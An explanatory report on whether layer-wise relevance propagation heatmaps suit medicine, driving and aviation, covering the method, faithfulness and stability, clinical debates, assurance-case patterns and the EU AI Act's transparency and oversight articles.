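# Layer-wise relevance propagation in safety-critical domains: is it suitable, and do people understand its explanations?

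## Background: heatmaps, safety-critical systems and the claim to be tested

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining the output of a neural network. It takes a score that the network computed for one input, such as the score for "train" on a photograph, and divides it among the parts of the input. For a photograph, the parts are pixels, and software usually shows their shares as colours over the picture, producing a heatmap. Researchers and engineers recommend these heatmaps for medicine, transport and other fields where a wrong output can injure people. They argue that a person who can see what a network relied on can judge whether to trust it.

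That recommendation makes several claims, some about the method and some about the people who read its output. Evidence for one claim is seldom evidence for another.

### What a classifier computes

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. It computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score.

A neural network for image classification consists of layers of units. Pixels enter at the bottom layer and class scores come out at the top. Each unit multiplies its inputs from the layer below by a set of weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. Unit j therefore outputs xⱼ = g(Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ), where the xᵢ are the inputs, the wᵢⱼ the weights, bⱼ the constant and g the non-linear function. A common choice of g replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged.

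A training algorithm sets the weights automatically, adjusting them in small steps over many labelled examples until the scores fit the labels. Developers then measure how often the network is right on a test set of labelled examples that they kept out of training.

Every number in a trained network can therefore be inspected, yet researchers call the network a black box. Part of the reason is size. Even the fairly small Atari-playing network studied in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) has a layer that connects 3,136 units to 512, using about 1.6 million weights. Non-linearity is the deeper obstacle, according to *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), which introduced LRP.

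In a linear model a feature has the same weight for every input, so a person can tell from the weights which features matter. In a non-linear model, this can change from one input to the next. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate the difference with measurements of iris flowers. Their linear classifier separates the species by sepal width for every flower, while their non-linear one uses combinations of width and length that differ from flower to flower. In a network, this happens when g turns negative sums into zero. A unit at zero passes nothing on, so its outgoing weights have no effect on the output for that input, however large they are. A different photograph activates a different set of units. Because the weights determine what the network computes for every input, they do not show on their own what mattered for a particular one.

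### Heatmaps as post-hoc explanations

A developer who wants a readable model can build one, such as a short formula over a few measured quantities. To get a post-hoc explanation, the developer instead runs a separate procedure on a trained network, without changing the network. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods for analysing tissue images, also sorts explanations by scope. A local explanation concerns one case, such as a single slide, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves across a population of cases. The review places LRP in a family of methods that are typically post hoc and local.

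Suppose a network receives a photograph of a locomotive at a station and outputs "train". LRP gives each pixel a relevance, its share of the score for "train". Pixels that count towards "train" have positive relevance and appear red, those that count against it have negative relevance and appear blue, and those with little relevance are pale. In this heatmap, the locomotive is pale and the rails are red. A reader might infer that the network recognises trains by their tracks, so it could output "train" for an empty track and miss a locomotive displayed without tracks in a museum.

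The example is based on a real model, though one of a different type. In *Analyzing Classifiers* (2016), Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues computed LRP heatmaps for a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of small image patches, and found that the heatmaps marked rail tracks for the class "train". They listed this among results that make sense to a human reader, as a sign that the heatmaps were meaningful. A joint press release about work by several of the same researchers, Fraunhofer HHI's *How intelligent is Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), called sorting images by rails a naive strategy and said the system had not solved the task of identifying trains. Both readings are defensible, because rails are a decent sign of a train in holiday photographs but a terrible one at a level crossing. The readers' verdicts depended on the use they had in mind for the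 classifier, which the heatmap does not show.

A heatmap is also a limited explanation. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out in the 2019 paper that an ideal explanation would lay out the whole causal chain from input to output, and that no such explanation is available. A heatmap only gives each pixel a score. If it marks the rails red, it doesn't show whether the network responded to their colour, their parallel lines or the gravel between them.

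The local scope of heatmaps matters just as much for safety. People who certify a system want to know how it will behave on all the inputs it is likely to receive, but a heatmap covers only one input that the system has already processed. Drawing conclusions about the other inputs requires either many heatmaps or an assumption that the system handles those inputs in a similar way.

### Where LRP comes from

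LRP passes the output score backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer so that the shares add up to the score. Bach and colleagues published it in 2015 for neural networks and for "bag of words" models, an older type of image classifier. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes later extensions to recurrent networks, transformers (the design behind current language models) and state space models. In *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), Lee and Millan Arias ran a version of LRP on 15 architectures, including one for audio.

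LRP is a family of methods. The 2015 paper defines it by a set of constraints, and users must choose a propagation rule, the formula for dividing a unit's relevance among the units that feed into it. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) reports that classic LRP cannot run on several recent families of image model, and supplies new rules for most of them. A recommendation to use LRP in hospitals should therefore specify the rule and the network.

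When Bach and colleagues proposed layer-wise relevance propagation, they wrote that a human expert could use the heatmaps to "intuitively" verify a classification. They also declared patent applications, including one on assigning relevance scores in artificial neural networks. The applications are not improper, but they are a reason to distinguish later studies by the developers from those by other groups.

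### Safety-critical uses, and what people recommend for them

A use is safety-critical if a failure can kill or injure people or cause comparable harm. In *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Samek and Müller (2019), who both helped develop LRP, contrast such uses with a phone camera, where failing to recognise a person has little consequence. The term describes the use rather than the model, so a network that finds pedestrians in pictures is safety-critical in a car but not in a photo album.

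In medicine, an example of a safety-critical system is a classifier that labels a tissue sample malignant or benign. In driving, an example is a network that marks out pedestrians in a camera image. Weinberger, Fröhler and colleagues (2025) applied LRP to this case and two others in *Applying Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation on U-Net Architectures*. In aviation, the use case in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) is a network that estimates an aircraft's position relative to a runway.

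Only the tissue model in this list is an ordinary classifier. The pedestrian network labels the image pixel by pixel, and the runway network outputs a position. LRP divides up an output, so for these systems someone must first choose which output to divide. Weinberger and colleagues propagate the whole labelled image back at once, which is efficient but yields a single heatmap for many small decisions.

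The developers have recommended LRP for such fields in fairly strong terms. A July 2019 Fraunhofer article says AI must be absolutely reliable in medical diagnostics and "security-critical areas", and presents LRP as a technology that "reveals unreliable problem solution strategies". Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had already argued that a self-driving car needs a guarantee that its model relies on the right features, which requires explainable models. Weinberger's group, which is not among the developers, likewise notes that wrong decisions in medicine and transport can lead to deaths, and that AI systems still struggle to meet regulators' demands. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) describes explanation methods as "especially useful in safety-critical domains", since engineers and medical practitioners must know exactly what a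 network is attending to. Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, proposed LRP heatmaps for networks that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, because opaque decisions make such networks hard to use in the clinic.

### The recommendation as an argument

These texts mostly don't explain how LRP's heatmaps would make patients and passengers safer. The argument needs something like the following premises.

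1. Safety work on neural networks needs insight into how they reach their outputs, and test scores do not give that insight.
2. An LRP heatmap is faithful: it reports what the network actually used.
3. The heatmap is stable: it stays the same when nothing relevant has changed.
4. People read the heatmap correctly, and come away with a true idea of how the network behaves.
5. Reading it leads them to better decisions than they would have made without it.

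If all five hold, LRP is suitable for safety-critical use. Each can fail on its own.

A hospital might test a tissue classifier on thousands of patients, find that it does as well as the pathologists in every group of patients, and see no need for insight into which pixels influenced its decisions. Some specialists lean this way. Innani and colleagues describe a panel of 37 experts, convened by the oncology society ESMO, who counted performance and generalizability among the essential requirements for AI-based biomarkers but treated explainability as only recommended. If they are right, even a flawless heatmap is optional.

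A heatmap lacks faithfulness if it marks the locomotive when the network relied on the rails. Readers would probably like this heatmap more than a faithful one, because they expect the locomotive to matter. It has plausibility, which means that it matches what a person expects. Even a reader who understands it perfectly will come away with a false belief about the network.

Stability is a little harder to separate from faithfulness. Suppose two copies of the photograph differ only by noise too faint to notice. The score for "train" is the same for both, but the red lies on the rails in one heatmap and on the sky in the other. The method may be at fault, or the noise may have changed which pixels the network used, in which case both heatmaps are faithful and the network is unstable. Either way, someone who saw only one heatmap would draw a conclusion that the other would undermine. The choice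 of propagation rule raises a similar worry, because two engineers can apply different rules to the same network and photograph and get different heatmaps.

Premise 4 can fail even when the heatmap is faithful and stable. Suppose the red band along the rails also touches the wheels, and one reader wrongly concludes that the network recognises wheels. Another reader interprets the colours correctly but takes them for a general rule about the network, although they apply only to a single photograph. Premise 4 fails for both readers.

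Even a correctly read heatmap may not help. A pathologist can understand that the classifier relied on one cluster of cells and still not know whether its diagnosis is right, because the cluster would look equally suspicious either way. The pathologist may even do worse with the heatmap than without it, if the mere presence of an explanation makes a wrong diagnosis easier to accept.

The argument needs all five premises, so moderate confidence in each one gives much less confidence in the argument as a whole. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five hold would be about 33%. The figures are made up and the premises are surely not independent, so this only illustrates how quickly confidence can fall as premises are added. If any premise is false, this argument for relying on LRP fails, but LRP may still have more modest uses.

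How accurate a heatmap must be, and how well it must be understood, depends a good deal on who is reading it. A developer who sees the rails highlighted in a photograph of a train can treat this as a hunch, paint out the rails, run the network again and see whether the score for "train" drops. An occasional misleading heatmap then wastes only an afternoon. A clinician with a patient waiting or a driver in traffic can't run that test, so the heatmap has to be right and they have to read it correctly the first time.

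## Why explanations are valued where errors injure people

The first premise of the argument for LRP is that safety work on neural networks requires insight into how they reach their outputs, which test scores do not provide. This premise arises because the ordinary methods of safety engineering don't fit trained networks well.

### Testing without a specification

Engineers who build conventional safety-critical software start from written requirements. For a hospital ventilator, one requirement might be that an alarm sounds within two seconds if the pressure in the tube passes a set limit. They then check that the finished software meets each requirement (verification) and that the requirements suit the intended use (validation).

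Developers train networks to recognise pedestrians because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels count as one. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) examines a network that predicts when an intensive-care patient can come off a ventilator. The safety requirement is that "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely", where extubation means removing the breathing tube. This is a sensible goal, but a tester can't use it to determine the right output for a particular patient. Developers often use human performance as the standard instead, but that standard varies because doctors differ from one another, a single doctor's performance changes over time, and specialists may disagree about the best treatment.

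Labelled examples therefore have to replace a specification, and a network can match the labels for bad reasons. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, give an example from the same ventilator task. They trained two networks of different design on records of 1,839 hospital admissions and tested them on 231 others. The networks were right 86.5% and 87.1% of the time.

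They then scored the input variables with DeepLIFT, a method related to LRP that compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input. In the first network, ethnicity, gender and age had almost no importance, while things a clinician would check, such as the depth of the patient's breaths and the ventilator's mode, mattered a good deal. The second network gave more importance to age and gender, but someone choosing by accuracy alone would have picked it.

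If DeepLIFT's scores are roughly right, two networks with nearly the same accuracy can rely on different inputs, and the accuracy figures don't show the difference. McDermid and colleagues don't conclude that the first network is fairer, since a model that ignores gender can still discriminate through other variables. They also don't show that the second would harm more patients.

### Four purposes and their readers

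The demand for explanations is older than today's neural networks. In the late 1970s and 1980s, programmers built expert systems, which imitated specialists in fields such as medicine and geology by reasoning with explicit symbols. According to *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018), these systems needed explanations to help developers test them and to win users' trust. The software could print a trace of its reasoning, but developers often found the traces too complex to interpret, and users understood little of them because the reasoning did not resemble their own.

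Readers want different things from an explanation. McDermid and colleagues sort them by their role, why they want an explanation and when they need it. For safety work, this scheme reduces to roughly four purposes.

| Purpose | Who has it | When | What needs explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults before use | Developers, companies that provide the system, regulators | Before deployment | The model as a whole |
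| Accepting or rejecting one output | Clinicians, remote pilots, drivers | At the moment of decision | That output; for experts, also the model |
| Investigating an accident | Accident investigators, courts | Afterwards | The output and the model |
| Answering the person affected | Patients and others whom the output concerns | At the decision, or when they challenge it | That output |

An LRP heatmap explains only one output, so it doesn't suit every reader. Samek and Müller expect hospitals and the US medical regulator, the FDA, to be less interested in explanations for individual patients than in the patterns a system has learned from many patients.

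Jia and colleagues averaged DeepLIFT scores over the dataset to see which variables mattered most to their ventilator network overall. The highest-scoring variables, including how sedated the patient was and how much oxygen the ventilator supplied, agreed with a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators. Averaging works for such records because each variable means the same thing for every patient, but it would not work for ordinary photographs, where the same pixel can show sky in one picture and a signal box in another. Developers need some other way to combine heatmaps to learn how an image classifier behaves overall.

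The time available to study an explanation also matters. An investigator can spend a week on one output, while a clinician may have minutes and a driver perhaps a second. McDermid and colleagues doubt that explanations given on the road would help drivers at all.

The person affected often wants a justification, not just a description of what the network did. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* links explanation to doctors' concerns about liability and to the doctor-patient exchange that informed choice depends on.

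### Whether good test results are enough

Some bioethicists think hospitals should judge neural networks as doctors judge drugs, by whether they help patients. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium without being sure why it steadies mood. If careful trials show that a network diagnoses better than the alternatives, requiring it to explain itself does little for patients, and can harm them if hospitals choose a less accurate model as a result. A convincing explanation can also do harm. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that they were wrong.

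Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that developers don't have to choose between testing and explaining, because they should test thoroughly either way. They add that trials are slow and expensive and often enrol unrepresentative patients, so it helps to discard clinically implausible models before a trial begins. They also reject the comparison with drugs, arguing that hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines because the user of such a tool has to understand how it can fail. This last argument gives little support to heatmaps, since a hospital could use test results alone to teach its staff how a network tends to fail.

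*Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a 2018 study of a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. The network did very well at first but far worse on X-rays from elsewhere. It had relied on traces of one X-ray machine, which an intensive care unit used mostly for high-risk patients. A test on outside data exposed the fault, though the paper presents the case as a warning about black boxes. An explanation might have prompted that test sooner.

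The objection is harder to sustain for models trained on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. These models learned that asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals typically sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra care saved many of them. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to admit could have turned away some of the patients most at risk. The model would still pass testing, because test data from the same records, or from any other hospital with the same practice, would contain the same pattern. Someone who could see the association and knew how hospitals treat pneumonia patients with asthma would spot the danger.

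Defenders of testing can answer that the model was trained to predict who dies under current care and did so correctly, and that the mistake was using it for a different purpose. A trial of the model in its new role would have revealed the problem, but it would have put patients at risk, and inspecting the model first is much safer.

### False reassurance about single cases

The asthma problem concerns a whole model, which people can study at leisure, whereas a doctor who glances at a heatmap of one patient's scan is judging a single case. Ghassemi and colleagues argued in a 2021 critique, which Cinà and colleagues summarise, that explanation methods can be useful for describing a model in general but not for judging a single case. According to the critique, users often can't tell whether the explanation of that case is sensible, so they fall back on intuition.

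Suppose a heatmap marks a kidney-shaped region and a doctor assumes that the network responded to the kidney. The network may have responded to something else in the same pixels. Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* quotes a similar critique by Babic and colleagues, who warn that such explanations leave people with "the false impression that we understand it better".

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* compared seven heatmap methods with human experts at locating disease, and all seven did significantly worse. Agreement with experts is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, so a heatmap that misses the disease may still correctly show that the network relied on something else. Such a heatmap will mislead a doctor who takes the coloured region for the site of the disease, whether or not it is faithful. *Explainability and Trust in Deep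 Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, still counts instability, limited fidelity and insufficient clinical validation among the failings of current methods.

Cinà and colleagues answer that the objection mostly concerns images. In a health record each variable has a clear meaning, and a doctor who learns that a patient's glucose level drove a prediction can consider whether that makes sense. This is a good reply for health records, but they more or less concede the objection for images, which are the usual setting for LRP heatmaps.

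Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, appeal to results instead. They cite an experiment in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they saw heatmaps as well as the system's outputs. They mention another study in which people did worse with explanations than without, so the effect evidently depends on the conditions. They also argue that human experts often explain their judgements in ways that don't match how they reached them, and that doctors rely on those explanations anyway. This argument suits clinicians better than investigators, because an explanation that is wrong about the network might still improve a clinician's decisions on average, but it would lead an investigator to the wrong cause.

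### Models that people can read directly

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* for avoiding the problem by building interpretable models instead. Hatherley and colleagues quote the part of Rudin's argument about fidelity. An explanation that matched a model completely would be the model, making the original unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere.

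Rudin's fidelity argument counts most against methods that fit a simple substitute to a network's behaviour. LRP instead computes its shares from the network's own weights and activations. A heatmap leaves out almost everything about how the network works, but that doesn't make it false. Establishing whether LRP's shares are accurate takes experiments and mathematics, and the fidelity argument is not enough. Rudin's other complaint, that a heatmap shows which parts of an image mattered but not what the network did with them, does apply to LRP.

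The dispute then depends on whether readable models are less accurate. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) denies that they generally are. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, as the two ventilator networks did. This is called the Rashomon effect, and it gives a fair chance that at least one of the good models is simple. "Simple" here has to include carefully optimised decision trees and generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input variable.

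Measurements so far suggest that the performance lost by using a readable model varies with the task. The next two comparisons use AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In Jia and colleagues' study, the chosen network scored 0.923, against 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree. Some of this large gap may come from limited tuning of the other models, since a random forest, which combines many decision trees and usually beats a single one, scored only 0.748. The comparison also included no generalised additive model.

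*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) did include an additive model, and the gap was much smaller, with 0.917 for the black box and 0.900 for the additive model. To measure how much of the task explanations convey, the paper also built predictors from the explanations alone. The predictor from SHAP, a popular method for scoring input variables, reached 0.895. The paper concludes that an accurate black box with explanations performs well, since its users keep the accuracy and lose little insight. Rudin could use the same figures to argue for the additive model, since it conveys slightly more than the explanations do and lets people read the model itself.

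Additive models suit inputs with a fixed meaning, such as age or blood pressure, but single pixels have no such meaning. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) shares Rudin's preference but acknowledges that simple scoring systems may lack accuracy on complex data. It proposes newer designs, including models that learn from typical examples, called prototypes. Even a readable model can slightly mislead its readers. *No silver bullet* notes that someone reading the reasons for an output from a decision tree may list many conditions that made no difference to that output, so software still has to work out which ones mattered.

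The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Jia and colleagues say developers should prefer an interpretable model whenever it performs about as well as a black box, and Cinà and colleagues agree. The case for LRP therefore depends on no interpretable model being similarly accurate, which is more plausible for images than for tables of patient data.

### Which purposes need an explanation

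Accident investigators have the clearest need for explanations, because they want to know why a network missed a particular pedestrian, and a test score is only an average over many cases. They can rerun the network on altered copies of the recorded image, and a heatmap may suggest what to alter. McDermid and colleagues think a more powerful but opaque network might be justifiable in a self-driving car if explanation methods can support this kind of analysis.

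Developers looking for faults before a system is used also need explanations, mainly to find out what to test and fix. Jia and colleagues trained their ventilator network twice, once with and once without patients who had needed the breathing tube put back within 48 hours. Overall accuracy changed only slightly, but the version trained with these patients wrongly predicted that one patient was ready to have the tube removed. The researchers traced that error to the training data, found that three of the 15 most harmful examples were patients of this kind, and left all such patients out of the final version. They still say that their evidence would not justify using the network on patients, and that clinical trials will often be necessary.

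The case for explanations is weakest when someone is deciding whether to accept a single output. A clinician who knows how often the network is right for similar patients already has a basis for deciding whether to rely on it. A heatmap is worth adding only if experiments show that it helps the clinician tell right outputs from wrong ones. LRP is open to this objection because Bach and colleagues had an expert checking a single classification in mind when they proposed it. Some tools don't need to be explained during use. Cinà and colleagues give the example of software that speeds up medical image reconstruction in the background, where good testing might be enough.

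Patients are owed reasons whether or not the law requires them. *Data over dialogue* (2025) criticizes work on explainable medical AI for neglecting justification, and McDermid and colleagues argue that explanation methods can't provide it. People have to explain why they chose the training data and approved the system. A heatmap may help a doctor explain a scan to a patient, but a patient who asks why the hospital trusted the network needs to know how well it performed in testing and who it was tested on.

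## What would make an explanation suitable: assurance criteria, standards and law

People who recommend LRP for hospitals and cars seldom say what result would show that it is unsuitable there. An experiment could settle the question under this definition: an explanation is suitable for a safety task if it gives the people doing the task true information they need about the model, in a form they understand and in time to act on it, and if they then do the task better than they would without it.

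Evaluators need to name the task and the readers before testing whether LRP is suitable, since it could suit a developer but not a pathologist. They also need to set a pass mark before seeing the results, because almost any heatmap will occasionally help somebody.

### Assurance cases

Safety engineers have a standard way of setting out such conditions, called an assurance case or safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Engineers start with one broad claim, for example that a ventilator is safe for adults in intensive care, and split it into narrower claims until a test report or an analysis can support each one. A reviewer can then challenge any single step.

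Engineers often draw an assurance argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with rectangles for claims and circles for evidence. A small diamond marks a claim that is not yet fully supported. The diamond is useful for heatmaps, because people arguing for them tend to leave unsupported claims unstated.

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) describes successive versions of the argument for data collection, training, verification and use. While developers collect data, explanations can help them find gaps in it. Once the system is in use, explanations mainly help people understand single decisions. Evidence that heatmaps helped at one stage therefore doesn't show that they will help at another.

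### Ward and Habli's pattern

Ward and Habli offer a reusable outline for the part of an assurance case that concerns explanations. Its top claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. Anyone using the outline should first ask why the project needs interpretability, then specify the model, the kind of interpretability and the context. The claim divides into three branches, called right method, right context and right format.

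The method branch requires an explanation of the right type, local or global, that is faithful enough for its purpose. Ward and Habli insist on evidence both that the explanation is faithful and that it satisfies its readers.

They also relay three problems with post-hoc methods that developers have tuned for fidelity. These methods do not capture causes, small changes in the input can greatly alter their explanations, and several quite different explanations may match a model equally well, leaving no way to choose between them.

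The context branch covers time, setting and audience. A diagnostic tool may have to provide an explanation with every diagnosis, while a self-driving car may need to provide one only after an incident. Doctors gain nothing from an explanation that only the manufacturer's engineers can produce. The format branch requires explanations that the intended audience can understand and finds relevant.

Ward and Habli try out the pattern on a system that the AI company DeepMind built to diagnose retinal disease. One network turns a scan of the eye into a map of tissue types, and a second uses the map to produce a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians can look at the map, which resembles something they would work out themselves.

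For the system as a whole, the map is faithful by construction, because it is the diagnosing network's input and so must contain anything that network used. Ward and Habli acknowledge that neither network is itself explained. An LRP heatmap has no such guarantee, because the software computes it after the diagnosis, which would be the same even if the heatmap were wrong.

The example gives less evidence about format. Ward and Habli note that maps like this one are part of normal clinical practice, and infer that clinicians understand it. That is a good reason to expect understanding, but they cite no test of it. They also leave for future work the question of whether practitioners can use the pattern.

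### A heatmap beside each retinal diagnosis

Suppose a manufacturer replaces the two networks with a single network that takes a photograph of the retina and outputs a diagnosis. The clinic's software shows an LRP heatmap next to each diagnosis. The top claim might be that these heatmaps explain the diagnoses well enough for ophthalmologists who must accept or reject each one. Each branch of the pattern would need its own evidence.

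| Branch | What the manufacturer must show | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Method: type | Knowing which pixels mattered helps to judge a diagnosis | A list of the network's typical errors, marking those that a reader could notice from the location of the relevance |
| Method: faithfulness | The network used the regions that the heatmap marks | Experiments on this network, with this propagation rule, that alter marked and unmarked regions and compare the effects on the score; repeats with near-identical photographs |
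| Context: time | The heatmap appears before the ophthalmologist decides | Timings from the clinic during ordinary work |
| Context: setting | The heatmap is legible in the software the clinic uses | A trial run on the clinic's own screens |
| Context: audience | The people who see the heatmap are those for whom the manufacturer designed it | A record of who reads the results, including any nurses or technicians |
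| Format | Ophthalmologists draw correct conclusions from the colours | An experiment in which ophthalmologists predict the network's output on new photographs |

The type of explanation is easy to overlook, but the wrong type could invalidate the whole case. If the network mistakes a camera reflection for a sign of disease, a faithful heatmap marks the reflection, and an ophthalmologist who sees that it is only glare can reject the diagnosis. But if the network confuses two kinds of yellow deposit, one typical of ageing and the other of diabetes, the heatmap marks the deposit just as it would if the diagnosis were right. If most of the network's errors are of this second kind, a heatmap is the wrong type of explanation for the ophthalmologist, however faithful it is.

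The evidence on faithfulness has to come from the clinic's own network and propagation rule, since published results for other networks and rules are indirect evidence at best. Evidence on the format needs the same caution, because a study of how students read heatmaps of animals would be weak evidence of how ophthalmologists read heatmaps of retinas.

The table does not cover whether ophthalmologists make better decisions with the heatmap. The pattern's top claim concerns interpretability, and none of its branches addresses those decisions. Evidence about them belongs in the wider assurance case in which Ward and Habli place their pattern. The manufacturer would need to compare ophthalmologists' decisions with and without heatmaps, and count the wrong diagnoses they accept separately from the right ones they reject. A single accuracy figure could hide a rise in over-reliance if needless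 rejections fell at the same time.

### The ventilator case

Jia, Habli and colleagues went further and built a partial safety argument for a real model, their ventilator network. Its top claim is that the network meets the requirement for timely predictions. They split this claim by stage of development and use explanation methods to supply evidence at three points.

The researchers used influence functions to support the claim that training had met the safety requirement. These formulas estimate, without retraining the network each time, how much each training example raised or lowered a particular prediction. Based on these estimates, the researchers left out patients who had needed the breathing tube put back.

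The averaged DeepLIFT scores supported a claim of "valid clinical association", meaning that the network's outputs depend on factors with an accepted link to the patient's condition. These scores are the argument's closest equivalent to evidence from LRP. The claim depends on two others: that DeepLIFT was a reasonable method to choose, and that its scores agree with clinical knowledge. Jia and colleagues justify the choice of DeepLIFT on the general grounds that it copes with sudden jumps in a network's gradient and does not give a variable zero importance merely because the variable's effect has levelled off. They report no experiment showing that the scores were faithful to this network.

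Without such an experiment, agreement with clinicians mostly shows that the explanations are plausible. It is also some evidence that they are faithful to the network, since a badly unfaithful method would need some luck to pick clinically sensible variables out of 25. Changing those variables and watching the network's output would have been a more direct check. A developer using LRP on photographs would have even less evidence, because there is no published checklist of which pixels should matter.

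The third contribution came from counterfactual examples, which are altered versions of an input that change the model's output. Jia and colleagues used them to argue for robustness, meaning that small changes in the input should not flip a prediction. For one 78-year-old patient, the network gave continued ventilation a score of 0.93, where anything above 0.5 means that the patient should stay on the ventilator. Software then searched for changes that would reverse the prediction and found three sets, which lowered the score to 0.44, 0.17 and 0.36. Each set changed at least five measurements, and all three included a successful trial of breathing unaided.

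Jia and colleagues conclude that at least five measurements must change before this prediction flips. That is a little too strong, because finding three examples does not rule out another with fewer changes. They recognise that one patient cannot establish robustness for the whole model, and they mark that claim as unfinished.

Jia and colleagues give several reasons why explanations are not enough to assure safety. One is that explanations cannot support every part of the safety argument. For instance, developers must also show that the software is built correctly and always gives the same prediction for the same input. Jia and colleagues see no role for explanation methods in showing this and recommend established software engineering methods, such as automatic code analysis and measuring how much of the code the tests exercise.

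Another reason is that researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate explanation methods. Jia and colleagues cite two evaluations of heatmap methods. Plain gradients, which score each input by how strongly a tiny change in it would affect the output, passed the checks in one evaluation but did not stand out in the other. An assurance case that cites a heatmap therefore also needs an argument for trusting the method, and the evidence for that argument is still disputed.

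Explanations also cannot justify a model's behaviour. Jia and colleagues leave that judgement to clinicians, which seems right, but the evidence is then only as good as the clinicians' reading of it. For images, Jia and colleagues doubt that coloured regions will always suit this purpose, because a region may not match any concept clinicians have. In such cases they prefer methods that measure how much a concept chosen in advance by clinicians matters to the output. Whatever the method, developers have to produce the explanations again each time they update the model.

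### What the EU AI Act requires

Some researchers recommend explanation methods as a way to meet regulators' demands. In the European Union, the main demands come from the AI Act, which places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement. It can also be high-risk because it is connected with a product covered by a safety law listed in Annex I, such as those for medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops the system, from the deployer, who uses it. For a retinal network, the provider would typically be a manufacturer and the deployer a hospital.

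*Article 13* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's current text, requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and foreseeable risks and, "where applicable", describe its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The article therefore requires interpretable output but does not require an explanation method, and it does not mention LRP or any other technique.

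A manufacturer could plausibly comply by providing clear written guidance on what each diagnosis means, how often it is wrong and for which patients. The preamble goes further. According to *Recital 72* (as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), deployers should be able to understand how the system works. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but impose no duties of their own. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, an unofficial guide for engineers, presents explainability techniques as a possible aid to compliance, which is about as much as the legal text supports.

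*Article 14*, also in the European Commission's text, concerns the people who oversee a system in use. The provider must enable them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. The article gives "the interpretation tools and methods available" as an example of what to take into account when interpreting output, but it names no tool and does not oblige a provider to supply one.

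Because of the word "correctly", showing an ophthalmologist an LRP heatmap would not satisfy Article 14 if the heatmap led them to misread the diagnosis. A heatmap added for transparency would work against the article's aim if it increased over-reliance. Oversight also cannot replace good testing. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes the article's purpose, which is to reduce risks, especially those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those for accuracy and robustness.

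*Article 86*, in the same European Commission edition, lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions in which a deployer relies on a high-risk system. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. Ward and Habli note that lawyers had disputed whether the GDPR, the EU's earlier data protection law, contained any such right.

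Article 86 requires an explanation of a decision, which need not be an explanation of a network. A heatmap of a single output does not show how a hospital or an employer used that output. The article does not specify a technique, and it covers only part of safety-critical AI. It applies only to the uses in Annex III, so it excludes a medical device that is high-risk solely through Annex I. It also excludes safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*.

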